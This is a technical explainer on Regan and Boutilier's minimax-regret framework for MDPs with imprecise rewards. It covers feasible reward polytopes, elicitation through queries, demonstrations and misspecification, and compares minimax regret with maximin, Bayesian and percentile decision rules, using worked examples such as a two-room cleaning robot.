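# Minimax regret over a feasible set of reward functions: the framework of Regan and Boutilier and its limits

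## What is a feasible set of reward functions, and where does it come from?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Engineers have used MDPs to plan for computer systems that manage their own resources and for devices that guide people with dementia through daily tasks. Solving an MDP normally requires a reward function, which gives a number for how good each action is in each situation, but often nobody can supply one. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, worked on this case between 2009 and 2011. In their framework, the planner knows how the world responds to its actions, but knows only that the reward function belongs to a set of candidates, called the feasible set. For any reward function in the set, the loss from a course of action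 is how far it falls short of the best one for that function. The planner chooses the course of action whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest, a rule decision theorists call minimax regret. If that loss is still too big, the planner asks the user questions, and the answers shrink the set.

### States, policies and occupancy frequencies

An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, an initial distribution β over states, a reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it earns, and an optimal policy is one with the highest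 value.

A cleaning robot starts in the kitchen of a flat with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. In either room it can stay and clean or move to the other room, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving randomised policies aside, the robot can do three different things: clean the kitchen forever, move to the hall and clean there forever, or shuttle between the rooms without ever cleaning. The table gives the total discounted number of times each policy uses each state-action pair.

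| Policy | kitchen, stay | kitchen, move | hall, stay | hall, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen policy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall policy | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Shuttle policy | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The hall policy, for instance, moves once, at step 0, with weight 1. After that it stays in the hall at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9. These totals are the policy's occupancy frequencies, f(s, a). To get the value of a policy, multiply each frequency by the reward for that pair and add up the products:

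V = Σ f(s, a) r(s, a) = f · r

The kitchen policy is therefore worth 10 r(kitchen, stay), and the hall policy is worth r(kitchen, move) + 9 r(hall, stay). For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the rewards. Raising r(hall, stay) by 0.1 adds 0.9 to the hall policy's value, whatever the other rewards are. The frequencies depend only on the dynamics, so a planner can compute every row of the table without any information about what the user wants.

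A vector f ≥ 0 belongs to some policy exactly when it balances at every state. The frequency of being in s has to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it:

Σₐ f(s, a) = β(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′)

For the hall under the hall policy, this is 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). Given a valid f, dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy, so the literature treats frequencies and policies as interchangeable. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) prints the balance condition as γE⊤f + β = 0, where E is the transition matrix with 1 subtracted from every self-transition. Summed over all states, that equation reduces to 1 = 0, so no policy satisfies it. It must be a misprint, since a program that used it would have found no policy to return. The discount should apply only to the inflow.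 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct form, but multiplies all frequencies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1, rather than to 10 as in the table above.

### Why the rewards are hard to write down

A reward function requires precise numbers, but people who can easily say that one outcome is better than another struggle to say by how much. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier note that decision theorists have documented this difficulty at length, and that a designer may have to specify the reward function again for each new user because users want different things.

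A reward function can also require many numbers. The robot has four state-action pairs, but the model of a hand-washing assistant on which Regan and Boutilier test their methods has 3,012.

People can also confuse the immediate reward of an action with its long-term value. Suppose the robot's owner cares only about a clean hall: staying there is worth 0.3 per step, and every other reward is 0. If asked for the reward of moving from the kitchen to the hall, she should say 0, because the move itself cleans nothing. But she may well say 2.7, the value of the cleaning that follows. A planner that uses 2.7 as the reward for the move values the hall policy at 5.4 and the shuttle policy at 14.2. The robot then moves back and forth and cleans nothing, when the hall policy would have earned her 2.7.

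Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe this error as conflating terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to terminal ones. They construct a simple environment in which even slightly conflating the two in the reward function causes severe misalignment, so an agent that optimises the distorted rewards performs poorly when measured by the true ones. They also discuss how a common approach to reward learning can cause this conflation, so the error can occur even when the rewards are learned rather than written by hand.

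Sometimes the operator could in principle compute the reward of every state, but doing so would take too long. Regan and Boutilier note that in systems that allocate computing resources, the reward of a state may be the output of another computationally intensive process.

### The feasible set as a polytope

Regan and Boutilier's response is to drop the demand for one reward function. Write the rewards as a vector r with one coordinate for each state-action pair. Whatever anyone knows about r goes into a list of linear inequalities, and the feasible set R contains every vector that satisfies all of them:

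R = {r : Ar ≤ b}

Each row of the matrix A, together with the matching entry of b, defines one linear inequality. The reward functions that satisfy one inequality form a half-space, and those that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, which generalizes a convex polygon to any number of dimensions. Regan and Boutilier also assume that the polytope is bounded, so every reward has finite upper and lower limits. An MDP in which R replaces r is called an imprecise-reward MDP.

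Regan and Boutilier require linear inequalities so that a linear program can find the highest or lowest value a policy takes anywhere in the feasible set R. This works because a policy's value is linear in the reward function r, so the extreme always occurs at a corner of the polytope. The same holds for the difference in value between two policies, which is needed to calculate regret.

The feasible set R assigns no probabilities to the reward functions in it, so one in the middle of the polytope counts for no more than one at a far corner. A Bayesian would gradually adjust the probabilities of the candidates as evidence came in, whereas this method uses each piece of evidence to remove candidates and has no way to restore them.

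### Where the inequalities come from

The crudest way to get a feasible set is to ask an expert for plausible limits on each reward. In the two-room flat, suppose everyone agrees that moving earns nothing. Let k be the reward for cleaning the kitchen and h the reward for cleaning the hall. If the expert says that both lie between 0 and 1, that gives four inequalities, and the feasible set is a square of area 1. The kitchen policy is worth 10k, the hall policy 9h and the shuttle policy 0.

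The user's answers to questions add more constraints. In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which are yes-or-no questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?" A yes adds the inequality r(s, a) ≥ b, and a no adds the reverse. If the owner says that k is at least 0.5, that rules out the left half of the square. An answer that the set already implies, such as a yes to whether h is at least 0, rules out nothing, so the choice of question matters a good deal.

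A user who can't judge a number may still be able to judge behaviour. If she prefers policy g to policy f, then g is worth at least as much as f under her reward function:

(g − f) · r ≥ 0

This is again linear in r, because the frequencies are known constants. Suppose the owner says she prefers the hall policy to the kitchen policy. Then 9h ≥ 10k. Together with k ≥ 0.5, this leaves a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.56), (0.5, 1) and (0.9, 1) and an area of about 0.09, so the two answers have removed 91% of the square. More importantly, the hall policy is now optimal for every remaining reward function, so the planner can stop, even though k could still be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. The owner's preference for the hall policy would have been enough on its own. The approach relies on the hope that a good decision often requires far less information than a full reward function.

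Comparisons of trajectories work the same way. A trajectory is one particular run of states and actions, and its discounted counts take the place of the frequencies. Regan and Boutilier suggest showing users a summary that counts only the events that bear reward, since much of a full trajectory is irrelevant to the judgement. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build their method on such comparisons. Their reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable outcomes, which for a car journey might include duration and cost. If a passenger prefers a trip that is ten minutes shorter but costs four dollars more, then ten times the weight on a minute is at least four times the weight on a dollar, so a minute is worth at least 40 cents to her. This preference restricts the weights to a half-space. It constrains only their ratio, because doubling both weights leaves the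 preference unchanged. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assume only that the planner can order the possible rewards, without knowing their sizes. A tutor compares sequences of rewards, and the reward functions that agree with the tutor's preferences again form a polytope.

The planner may also have watched somebody act. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and in its simplest form it assumes that the behaviour was optimal. An optimal policy is at least as good as every alternative, so if the demonstrator's frequencies are fₑ, each policy f contributes an inequality:

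(fₑ − f) · r ≥ 0 for every f

One demonstration is therefore equivalent to a comparison with every other policy. With two actions and 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to list, but Kim and colleagues use a shorter description. The demonstrator is optimal under r exactly when some vector v, with one number per state, meets two conditions. The first is that v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state-action pair, which makes v an upper limit on what any policy can earn. The second is that β · v = fₑ · r, which means that the demonstrator reaches that limit. This description needs |S||A| inequalities, one equation and |S| extra unknowns.

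Any constant reward function, including the all-zero one, passes this test for any demonstrator because it makes every policy optimal. Observed behaviour alone therefore never reduces the set to a single candidate.

People are seldom optimal, so Kim and colleagues loosen the inequality. If a demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most ε, the constraint above becomes β · v − fₑ · r ≤ ε, which is still linear. With several imperfect demonstrators, the feasible set is the intersection of their constraints. One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as short cuts, and each demonstrator knew only one portal. Kim and colleagues picked one reward function from the feasible set and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under that function. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. With a standard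 method, which fits a single reward function on the assumption that the demonstrators are noisily optimal, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The grid is small and artificial, and it suits an approach that intersects constraints because each demonstrator is competent in a different place. Still, the result is decent evidence that constraints from poor demonstrators can together provide most of the information about rewards that a planner needs.

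A designer can also build the set by taking an existing reward function, written or learned, and allowing a margin of error around it, but any flaws in the original carry over to the set.

### Fewer dimensions

A polytope in 3,012 dimensions is hard to work with, and a user would have to answer questions for a very long time to shrink it. Shi and Knox's bound on the number of comparisons their method needs grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of unknown weights, so reducing that number is very useful.

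Most reward functions have structure that reduces the number of unknowns. The hand-washing assistant, which Regan and Boutilier adapted from an existing system called COACH, follows a person through a task of 14 steps. A state records how many steps the person has finished, how long the present step has taken and whether a prompt has already failed. The system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. Regan and Boutilier write the reward as a sum of four parts: a large bonus for finishing the task, a small one for completing a step, a penalty for delay, and a penalty for the prompt that depends on how intrusive it is. This reduces the number of unknowns from 3,012 to 12, so nobody needs to assess each combination of state and action separately. In their randomly generated test problems, seven yes-or-no variables give 128 states, but a reward that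 sums separate contributions from three of them has only six unknowns. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier develop methods of questioning for rewards of this kind and try them on assistive technology and the management of computing resources.

The geometry stays the same if the rewards are r = Φw, where Φ is a known matrix and w is a short vector of weights. The constraints Ar ≤ b become (AΦ)w ≤ b, and the value of a policy is linear in w, as it was in r. Treating moves as worthless in the two-room flat was the same kind of reduction, from four dimensions to two.

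But a user's preferences may not be additive. Boutilier's lecture slides (2014, *CSC2534 Lecture3*) use the example of a car with a colour, a number of doors and an engine power. A buyer's utility is additive over these attributes if and only if she is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken separately, the same probabilities. Suppose one coin toss gives her either a powerful red car or a weak grey one, and another gives her either a weak red car or a powerful grey one. Both give her a 50% chance of red and a 50% chance of a powerful engine. If she wants red only on a fast car, she will prefer the first toss, so no additive function represents her preferences. If Φ is still written for an additive reward, her true reward function lies outside the space the planner searches, even before elicitation begins.

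### The true reward function has to be in the set

Minimax regret guarantees only that, for each reward function in R, the chosen policy loses at most a certain amount. This guarantee covers the user's own loss only if her reward function, r*, is in R. The whole framework depends on this assumption, and each source of constraints can make it false.

If the robot owner's true rewards are k = 0.6 and h = 0.6, the kitchen policy is worth 6 and the hall policy 5.4. She correctly says that k is at least 0.5, but when shown the two policies, she mistakenly picks the hall. The feasible set is the same triangle as before, and her true reward function is outside it. The hall policy is optimal everywhere in the triangle, so the planner computes a largest possible loss of zero, but the actual loss is 0.6. The loss is small here because the two policies are close in value. People who misread a question,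 or who report long-term value when the planner needs immediate reward, can be wrong by any amount.

Later answers will not contradict the mistake if the planner chooses its questions efficiently. A good question cuts through the middle of the current set, so some reward functions remain whichever way the user answers, and the set never becomes empty. Shi and Knox count it as a merit of their method that the constraints never conflict and the user never has to answer the same question twice. But both properties follow from how the method picks its questions, and would hold even if the user answered by tossing a coin. To detect the robot's owner's mistake, the planner would have to ask a question whose answer the set already implies. Suppose it has since learned, correctly, that k is at least 0.6. Every h in the set is now at least 0.67. If the planner asks whether h is at least 0.65, she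 will truthfully say no, which leaves the set empty. A method designed to ask as few questions as possible would never ask that one. Shi and Knox rely instead on an oracle, whose answers the analysis assumes are right.

Observed behaviour brings a different risk, because the constraint depends on a theory of how the person acts. Suppose the owner's true rewards are k = 0.6 and h = 0.9, and that on reflection she weighs the future as the planner does, with γ = 0.9. The hall policy is then better for her, 8.1 against 6. But in daily life she is impatient and acts as if γ were 0.5, which makes staying in the kitchen worth 1.2 and going to the hall only 0.9, so she stays in the kitchen. A planner that watches her and assumes she acts optimally with γ = 0.9 adds the constraint 10k ≥ 9h. This excludes her true rewards, and the planner wrongly concludes that the kitchen policy is at least as good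 for her as the hall policy. The error comes from the planner's theory of her behaviour, not from a slip she could correct when asked.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much such errors matter in general. They consider the three usual theories of behaviour in IRL: that people act optimally, that they choose better actions with higher probability according to a fixed formula (Boltzmann rationality), and that they trade reward against randomness in their choices. For each theory, they work out how far real behaviour may depart from it before the inferred reward function is more than a given distance from the true one. Their distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike, which is the comparison that matters to a planner. They conclude that a very mild error in the theory can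 produce a very large error in the inferred rewards.

That result shows what is possible, but the evidence on what happens in practice is mixed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Skalse and Abate (2024), reviews earlier work, including an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021). The study confirmed that wrong theories of behaviour can lead to large errors, but also found that the errors shrink as the theory improves. Better psychology therefore helps, though Skalse and Abate doubt that it can ever help enough, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle much of cognitive science. The planner also cannot simply learn the theory and the rewards together from the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that a learner which favours simple joint explanations will always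 have degenerate ones available.

The obvious remedy is to allow some slack in the constraints. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the data exclude none of the reward functions they are trying to recover, which holds if every declared ε is at least as large as the demonstrator's real shortfall. The impatient owner falls short by 2.1. With ε = 2.1 the constraint becomes 9h − 10k ≤ 2.1, and her true rewards stay in the set, on its boundary. This weaker constraint removes 26% of the original square, compared with 45% for the strict version. Choosing ε this way also requires knowing the shortfall. When nobody knows it, Kim and colleagues propose starting with a generous ε and reducing it gradually while monitoring performance and constraint violations. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't guarantee that the reduction stops before the true reward function is excluded.

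The published experiments on minimax regret do not test the assumption that the feasible set contains the true reward function. To generate a test problem, Regan and Boutilier draw a true reward for each unknown and then place an interval of random size around it, so the starting set contains the true reward by construction. They set up the hand-washing problem in much the same way. Even Skalse and Abate, who study wrong assumptions, assume that the true reward function is among the learner's candidates.

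## What does minimising maximum regret recommend, and why prefer it to other rules?

A feasible set usually contains reward functions with different optimal policies, so a planner that knows only the set needs a rule for choosing a policy. The rest of this section assumes that the true reward function is in the set.

### The definitions and the guarantee

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009, define minimax regret in three stages. Let F be the set of all valid occupancy frequencies, so that each f in F stands for a policy. The regret of f under a reward function r is the value of the best policy for r minus the value of f:

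Regret(f, r) = max { g · r : g ∈ F } − f · r

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when f is optimal for r. The maximum regret of f is its largest regret over the feasible set R:

MaxRegret(f) = max { Regret(f, r) : r ∈ R }

The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy attains:

MinimaxRegret = min { MaxRegret(f) : f ∈ F }

These steps amount to a game. The planner commits to a policy f. An adversary who sees f then picks a feasible reward function r, and a policy g that is optimal for r, to maximise g · r − f · r. The adversary's best reply is the witness against f. The planner anticipates this reply and commits to the policy for which the maximum is smallest. The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case, since the user's preferences do not change in response to the planner's choice. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in their textbook *Games and Decisions*,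 warn that the similar picture of maximin as a game against a diabolical "Miss Nature" is often misleading.

If a policy f attains the minimax regret d, then g · r − f · r ≤ d for every feasible r and every policy g. This guarantees that, whichever feasible reward function is the user's, no other policy would have earned her more than d extra. No policy offers a better guarantee, because every policy falls short by at least d under some feasible reward function. The planner can compute d before it acts and without knowing the true rewards, so the user can see how far the policy might fall short and judge whether answering more questions is worth her time. The guarantee covers only expected value, so an unlucky run can still turn out worse.

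### Three policies and two reward functions

Suppose the feasible set contains two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, and the planner has three policies, A, S and B. Adding every reward function on the line between r₁ and r₂ would not change any policy's worst case, because the worst case always occurs at a corner of the set.

| Policy | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Regret under r₁ | Regret under r₂ | Lowest value | Maximum regret |
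|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin the planner chooses S, which earns 4 whichever reward function is true. Under minimax regret it chooses A. The maximum regret of A is 4, because if r₂ is true the planner earns 1 when B would have earned 5. The regret of S is 6 if r₁ is true.

A planner with a prior, meaning a probability for each reward function, can maximise expected value instead. If both reward functions are equally likely, the expected values are 5.5 for A, 4 for S and 2.5 for B, so the planner chooses A. A is best if the probability of r₁ is above 1/3, S if it is between 1/5 and 1/3, and B if it is below 1/5.

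The planner can reduce its maximum regret further by randomising. Suppose it chooses A with probability p and S otherwise. Its expected regret is 6(1 − p) under r₁ and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p under r₂. As p increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 5/9. The maximum regret is then 8/3, a third less than the 4 from always choosing A.

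No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. If the adversary chooses r₁ with probability 1/3 and r₂ with probability 2/3, the expected regret is 8/3 for A, 8/3 for S and 10/3 for B. Every mixture of the three therefore has an expected regret of at least 8/3 against this adversary, and its maximum regret can't be lower than that.

At the adversary's odds, A and S both have an expected value of 4, so a Bayesian who began with those odds would be happy with either policy or any mixture of the two. But a Bayesian starts with the odds, whereas here they result from the calculation and depend on which policies are available.

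### Is it sensible to randomise?

The set F contains the frequencies of randomised policies as well as deterministic ones, so Regan and Boutilier's rule always allows randomising, which has long been disputed. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between A and S still ends up with one or the other. If the coin selects S and r₁ is true, she loses 6, which is more than she could have lost by choosing A outright. The bound of 8/3 limits only her expected loss before the toss.

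A Bayesian never needs to randomise, because the expected value of a mixture is an average of the expected values of its parts, and at least one part is as good as the average. Luce and Raiffa quote the statistician Herman Chernoff, who suspected that people need to randomise only when limited computing ability has made them oversimplify the problem. Halpern and Leung (2013) point out in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that some agents may find it difficult to randomise, or be unable to do so with the exact probabilities required.

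In a sequential problem, the planner can often hedge without tossing a coin. In the cleaning robot example, the rewards for cleaning the kitchen (k) and the hall (h) could each be anything from 0 to 1. The kitchen policy, worth 10k, has a maximum regret of 9, reached when k = 0 and h = 1. The hall policy, worth 9h, has a maximum regret of 10. The best randomised policy has a maximum regret of 4.74. It has the robot leave the kitchen with a probability of about 8% at each step and stay in the hall once it gets there.

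Now suppose the robot cleans the kitchen for seven steps, then moves to the hall for good. This is worth 5.22k + 4.31h, and its maximum regret is 4.78. By dividing its time, the robot gets nearly all the benefit of randomising, though it must count steps, and its bound doesn't depend on the result of a coin toss. The objection to randomising is therefore weaker here than for one-off choices. It still applies in full where the first move is irreversible and the planner cannot divide its time.

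### From Savage to reward functions

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement on maximin, the rule Abraham Wald had used in his theory of statistical decisions. Halpern and Leung also credit Niehans with the idea. Regan and Boutilier remark that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. In Savage's setting, the chooser knows her own utilities but not some fact about the world, such as whether an egg is rotten.

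Craig Boutilier and others applied minimax regret to the reverse problem, where the facts are known but the utilities are not. In *Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues considered products with many features, where hard constraints determine which combinations are possible and the system knows only part of the buyer's utility function. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006) adds methods for asking the buyer questions until the regret is small. In tests, several of these methods needed few questions and ran fast enough for a live conversation. The buyer makes a single choice, so there are no transitions or discounting. Regan and Boutilier extended the approach to MDPs by replacing the product with a policy and the utility function with a reward function.

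Savage's case against maximin is stronger when the utilities are unknown than when the facts are. Luce and Raiffa present the argument with money. Suppose you will receive $10 if a particular state of the world is the true one, whatever you choose. This bonus gives you no reason to choose differently, but it can change the choice under maximin. It can't change the choice under minimax regret, because it adds the same $10 to every option in that state, including the best one, and so leaves each option's regret unchanged.

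Reward functions contain bonuses of this kind by accident, because their zero point is arbitrary. If the discount factor is 0.9, adding 1 to every reward under r₂ adds 10 to the value of every policy without changing the user's preferences. But A, S and B are now worth 11, 14 and 15 under r₂, so their lowest values are 10, 4 and 0, and a planner using maximin switches from S to A. Each policy's regret stays the same, so a planner using minimax regret doesn't change its choice. Knowing that S earns at least 4 is useful only if zero means the same thing under every feasible reward function. It could if the rewards are in dollars, or if every candidate gives zero to switching the robot off. Where nothing fixes the zero, the best reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin is that its choice doesn't depend on where the zero is.

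Regret still needs a common unit. Doubling all the rewards under r₂ also leaves the user's preferences unchanged, but it raises A's maximum regret to 8 while S's stays at 6, so the planner switches to S. Chernoff made a related objection in 1954, quoted by Luce and Raiffa, that nobody has shown that differences in utility measure regret, or that falling from 5 to 3 is as bad as falling from 11 to 9. Maximin and expected value need a common unit too. After the doubling, A and S both have an expected value of 6 under an even prior.

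A designer can supply a unit by fixing two outcomes at 0 and 1 in every candidate reward function and measuring other outcomes against them. Regan and Boutilier note that the planner can put its bound queries in this form, as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. But fixing a different pair of outcomes could change the unit and the recommendation, so the choice of scale deserves as much scrutiny as the limits of the feasible set.

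### What the other rules need and promise

Regan and Boutilier report that most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters used maximin, which requires no prior and guarantees the planner a minimum value. The usual complaint is that it is too cautious. Luce and Raiffa compare an option that yields 0 or 100 with one that always yields 1. Maximin selects the second, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. In the robot's flat, maximin cannot choose between policies. One feasible reward function gives nothing for cleaning either room, so every policy has a lowest value of zero, including the policy of shuttling between the rooms forever. Under that reward function every policy also has zero regret, so it does not affect the minimax-regret choice.

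Maximising expected value requires a prior over the feasible set. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the expected value of f is f · r̄, where r̄ is the average reward function under the prior. The planner therefore only has to solve an ordinary MDP with rewards r̄. Halpern and Leung note that, under a single prior, minimising expected regret always ranks options the same way as maximising expected value. Expected regret is the average value of the best policy for each r, minus f · r̄. The first term does not depend on f, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising f · r̄.

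A Bayesian planner's prior does not limit how much it can lose under a particular reward function. If the prior makes r₂ 90% likely, the planner chooses B, and loses 10 if r₁ is true. Regan and Boutilier criticise Bayesian methods for this. They also claim that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute than Bayesian ones. That seems doubtful for a planner that already has r̄, because it only has to solve an ordinary MDP, which is much easier than minimising maximum regret. The real difficulties of the Bayesian approach are getting a prior that anyone can defend and recomputing r̄ after each answer.

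Erick Delage and Shie Mannor (2007) proposed a percentile criterion that also uses a prior. The planner fixes a small probability ε, scores each policy by the highest y that its value meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and chooses the policy with the highest score. If ε is 10% and the prior is even, the planner can't ignore either reward function, so it chooses S, as under maximin. If r₁ instead has a probability of only 5%, the planner can ignore it and choose B, which earns 5 with 95% probability and loses 10 otherwise. Regan and Boutilier describe the criterion as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but say that it isn't fully Bayesian and doesn't bound the loss.

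| Rule | What the planner needs | Choice in the example | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Feasible set; common unit and zero | S | A value of at least 4 |
| Minimax regret | Feasible set; common unit | A, or a 5/9 to 4/9 mixture of A and S | A loss of at most 4, or at most 8/3 in expectation |
| Expected value | Prior; common unit | A, with an even prior | The highest average value, if the prior is right |
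| Percentile | Prior; ε; common unit and zero | S, with an even prior and ε = 10% | A minimum value with probability 1 − ε, if the prior is right |

Some rules compromise between these. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, start from a best guess at the rewards and maximise a weighted sum of a policy's value under the guess and its lowest value over the set. If the guess is r₁, the planner switches from S to A once the guess has more than a third of the weight. Their algorithm finds the best policies for every weight, so the user can see the whole trade-off before choosing a policy. They tested it on a machine with uncertain running costs, which its owner could replace at a known price. Policies that relied mostly on the guess did well on average over 300 simulated sets of costs, but badly when the score penalised large deviations.

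Halpern and Leung modify minimax regret by giving each candidate a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regret by that weight. Their candidates are probability distributions, but the same arithmetic works for reward functions. If r₂ has weight 1 and r₁ has weight 1/4, the largest weighted regrets of A, S and B are 4, 1.5 and 2.5, so the planner chooses S. As evidence comes in, the weights of candidates that predicted it poorly fall towards zero, and the rule gradually turns into maximising expected utility. Weighting removes the sharp boundary between reward functions that count fully and those that don't count at all, but the method requires a model of how likely each answer is under each candidate, which the plain feasible set doesn't need.

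### Dependence on the menu

Critics most often object that adding an option can reverse the rule's ranking of two others, even when the new option isn't chosen. For example, adding a policy D worth 0 under r₁ and 9 under r₂ raises the best attainable value under r₂ from 5 to 9, so every old policy's regret under r₂ goes up by 4. The maximum regrets are now 8 for A, 6 for S, 10 for B and 10 for D. A planner that doesn't randomise therefore switches from A to S, although it has learned nothing about the rewards and doesn't choose D.

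Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce and Raiffa illustrate how odd it looks with a doctor who decides that a patient has tuberculosis. When the nurse reminds him that he may also record himself as undecided, he tells the nurse to mark the patient as not having tuberculosis. Chernoff considered such violations a very serious fault in minimax regret.

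In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs with a load of cupcakes. It can carry on, go back for more, or check how many are broken, which lowers its payoff. Carrying on gains 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Checking has the lowest maximum regret, 4,999. If the robot is also offered a gamble that doubles the gains and losses of carrying on, the maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999. Carrying on now has the lowest, 10,000, so the robot carries on. Adding an option that the rule does not choose has changed its choice among the original three.

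Someone who controls the menu of options could exploit this. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable artificial option. For example, B has the highest maximum regret of the original three options. If somebody adds a policy worth −5 under r₁ and 16 under r₂, the maximum regrets of A, S and B are then 15, 12 and 11. The new policy's own maximum regret is 15, so the planner chooses B.

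Randomising changes the effect but does not remove it. With D available, the best mixture gives A probability 5/9, D probability 4/9 and S none, and its maximum regret is 40/9. This change is unsurprising because the planner now uses D. But suppose instead that the added policy is worth 0 under r₁ and 5.5 under r₂. With only A and S available, the best mixture gives A probability 5/9 and S probability 4/9. Adding the new policy changes both probabilities to 1/2, even though the new policy itself gets none and the planner could already have chosen the even mixture without it.

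Choosing the policy that wins every pairwise comparison would stop third options from interfering, but Luce and Raiffa show that such a policy may not exist. Take three options worth (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) in three states. The first beats the second, with a maximum regret of 5 against 10. The second beats the third, with 6 against 8, and the third beats the first, with 5 against 9. Every option loses to another, so the rule selects none of them. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes more generally that no single preference order can represent regret minimisation, and that a theory of it has to specify what the agent chooses from each menu separately.

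### What each rule gives up

Whether menu dependence is a good reason to reject minimax regret depends on what a rule must give up to avoid it. Milnor studied such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951) through axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. Puppe and Schlag give a modern version of his results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006), starting with conditions that maximin and minimax regret both meet. A rule should rank all the options in a menu without cycles. It should ignore the labels of options and states, and prefer an option that is better in every state. It should never rank a coin toss between two equally good options below either of them. Small changes in value should not abruptly reverse the ranking, and listing the same state twice should make no difference.

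Puppe and Schlag then prove that maximin is the only rule that meets the shared conditions and is unaffected by irrelevant alternatives and by bonuses that are the same in every state. They also prove that minimax regret is the only rule that meets the shared conditions and is unaffected by bonuses, even when they differ between states, and by new options that are not the unique best in any state. The proofs require the ranges of possible payoffs in different states to overlap, as they do for r₁ and r₂.

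So no rule can meet the shared conditions and also ignore both irrelevant alternatives and state-dependent bonuses. By the first result, such a rule would have to be maximin, which is sensitive to those bonuses. A planner without a prior must therefore accept either menu dependence or dependence on an arbitrary zero.

Using a prior avoids both, but breaks one of the shared conditions. An uneven prior treats the labels of the reward functions as meaningful, while an even prior depends on how the planner lists them. Suppose r₂ appears three times in the list, perhaps because three versions of it differ in a detail that affects none of the policies. Under an even prior, the average values of A, S and B then become 3.25, 4 and 3.75, and the planner switches from A to S. Luce and Raiffa, who sympathise with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, report a theorem about rules that meet a version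 of that condition, ignore state-dependent bonuses and satisfy a few milder requirements. Any such rule must choose only options that are best under some fixed prior. Someone who finds all of these requirements compelling should find a prior and give up on minimax regret.

The claim that state-dependent bonuses should not matter can also be disputed. Luce and Raiffa consider a pessimist who focuses more on whichever state looks worse. A large bonus in one state can change which state that is, so she may reasonably choose differently. They answer that the same instinct would lead her to prefer an option that yields 100 or 0, depending on the state, to one that yields 500 or −0.01, which few people would accept. The pessimist's position is even weaker for reward functions, because the bonus may only reflect where the designer set zero.

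### How defenders reply

Defenders of minimax regret point out that adding an option can change its ranking of the others only if the new option is strictly the best in some state. This condition holds under the axioms in Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) and under Halpern and Leung's version of them. A policy worth 3 under both r₁ and r₂ could therefore never affect the choice between A and S. D can, because it earns 9 under r₂, where the planner could previously get no more than 5. Choosing A now risks a larger avoidable loss, which a rule meant to limit such losses has to take into account.

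This makes minimax regret immune to a well-known sales trick, in which a shop adds a plainly inferior product to make a similar one look attractive. *Maximin Safety* (2015) studies a mirror-image rule that measures each option against the worst alternative instead of the best, and such decoys can change what that rule recommends.

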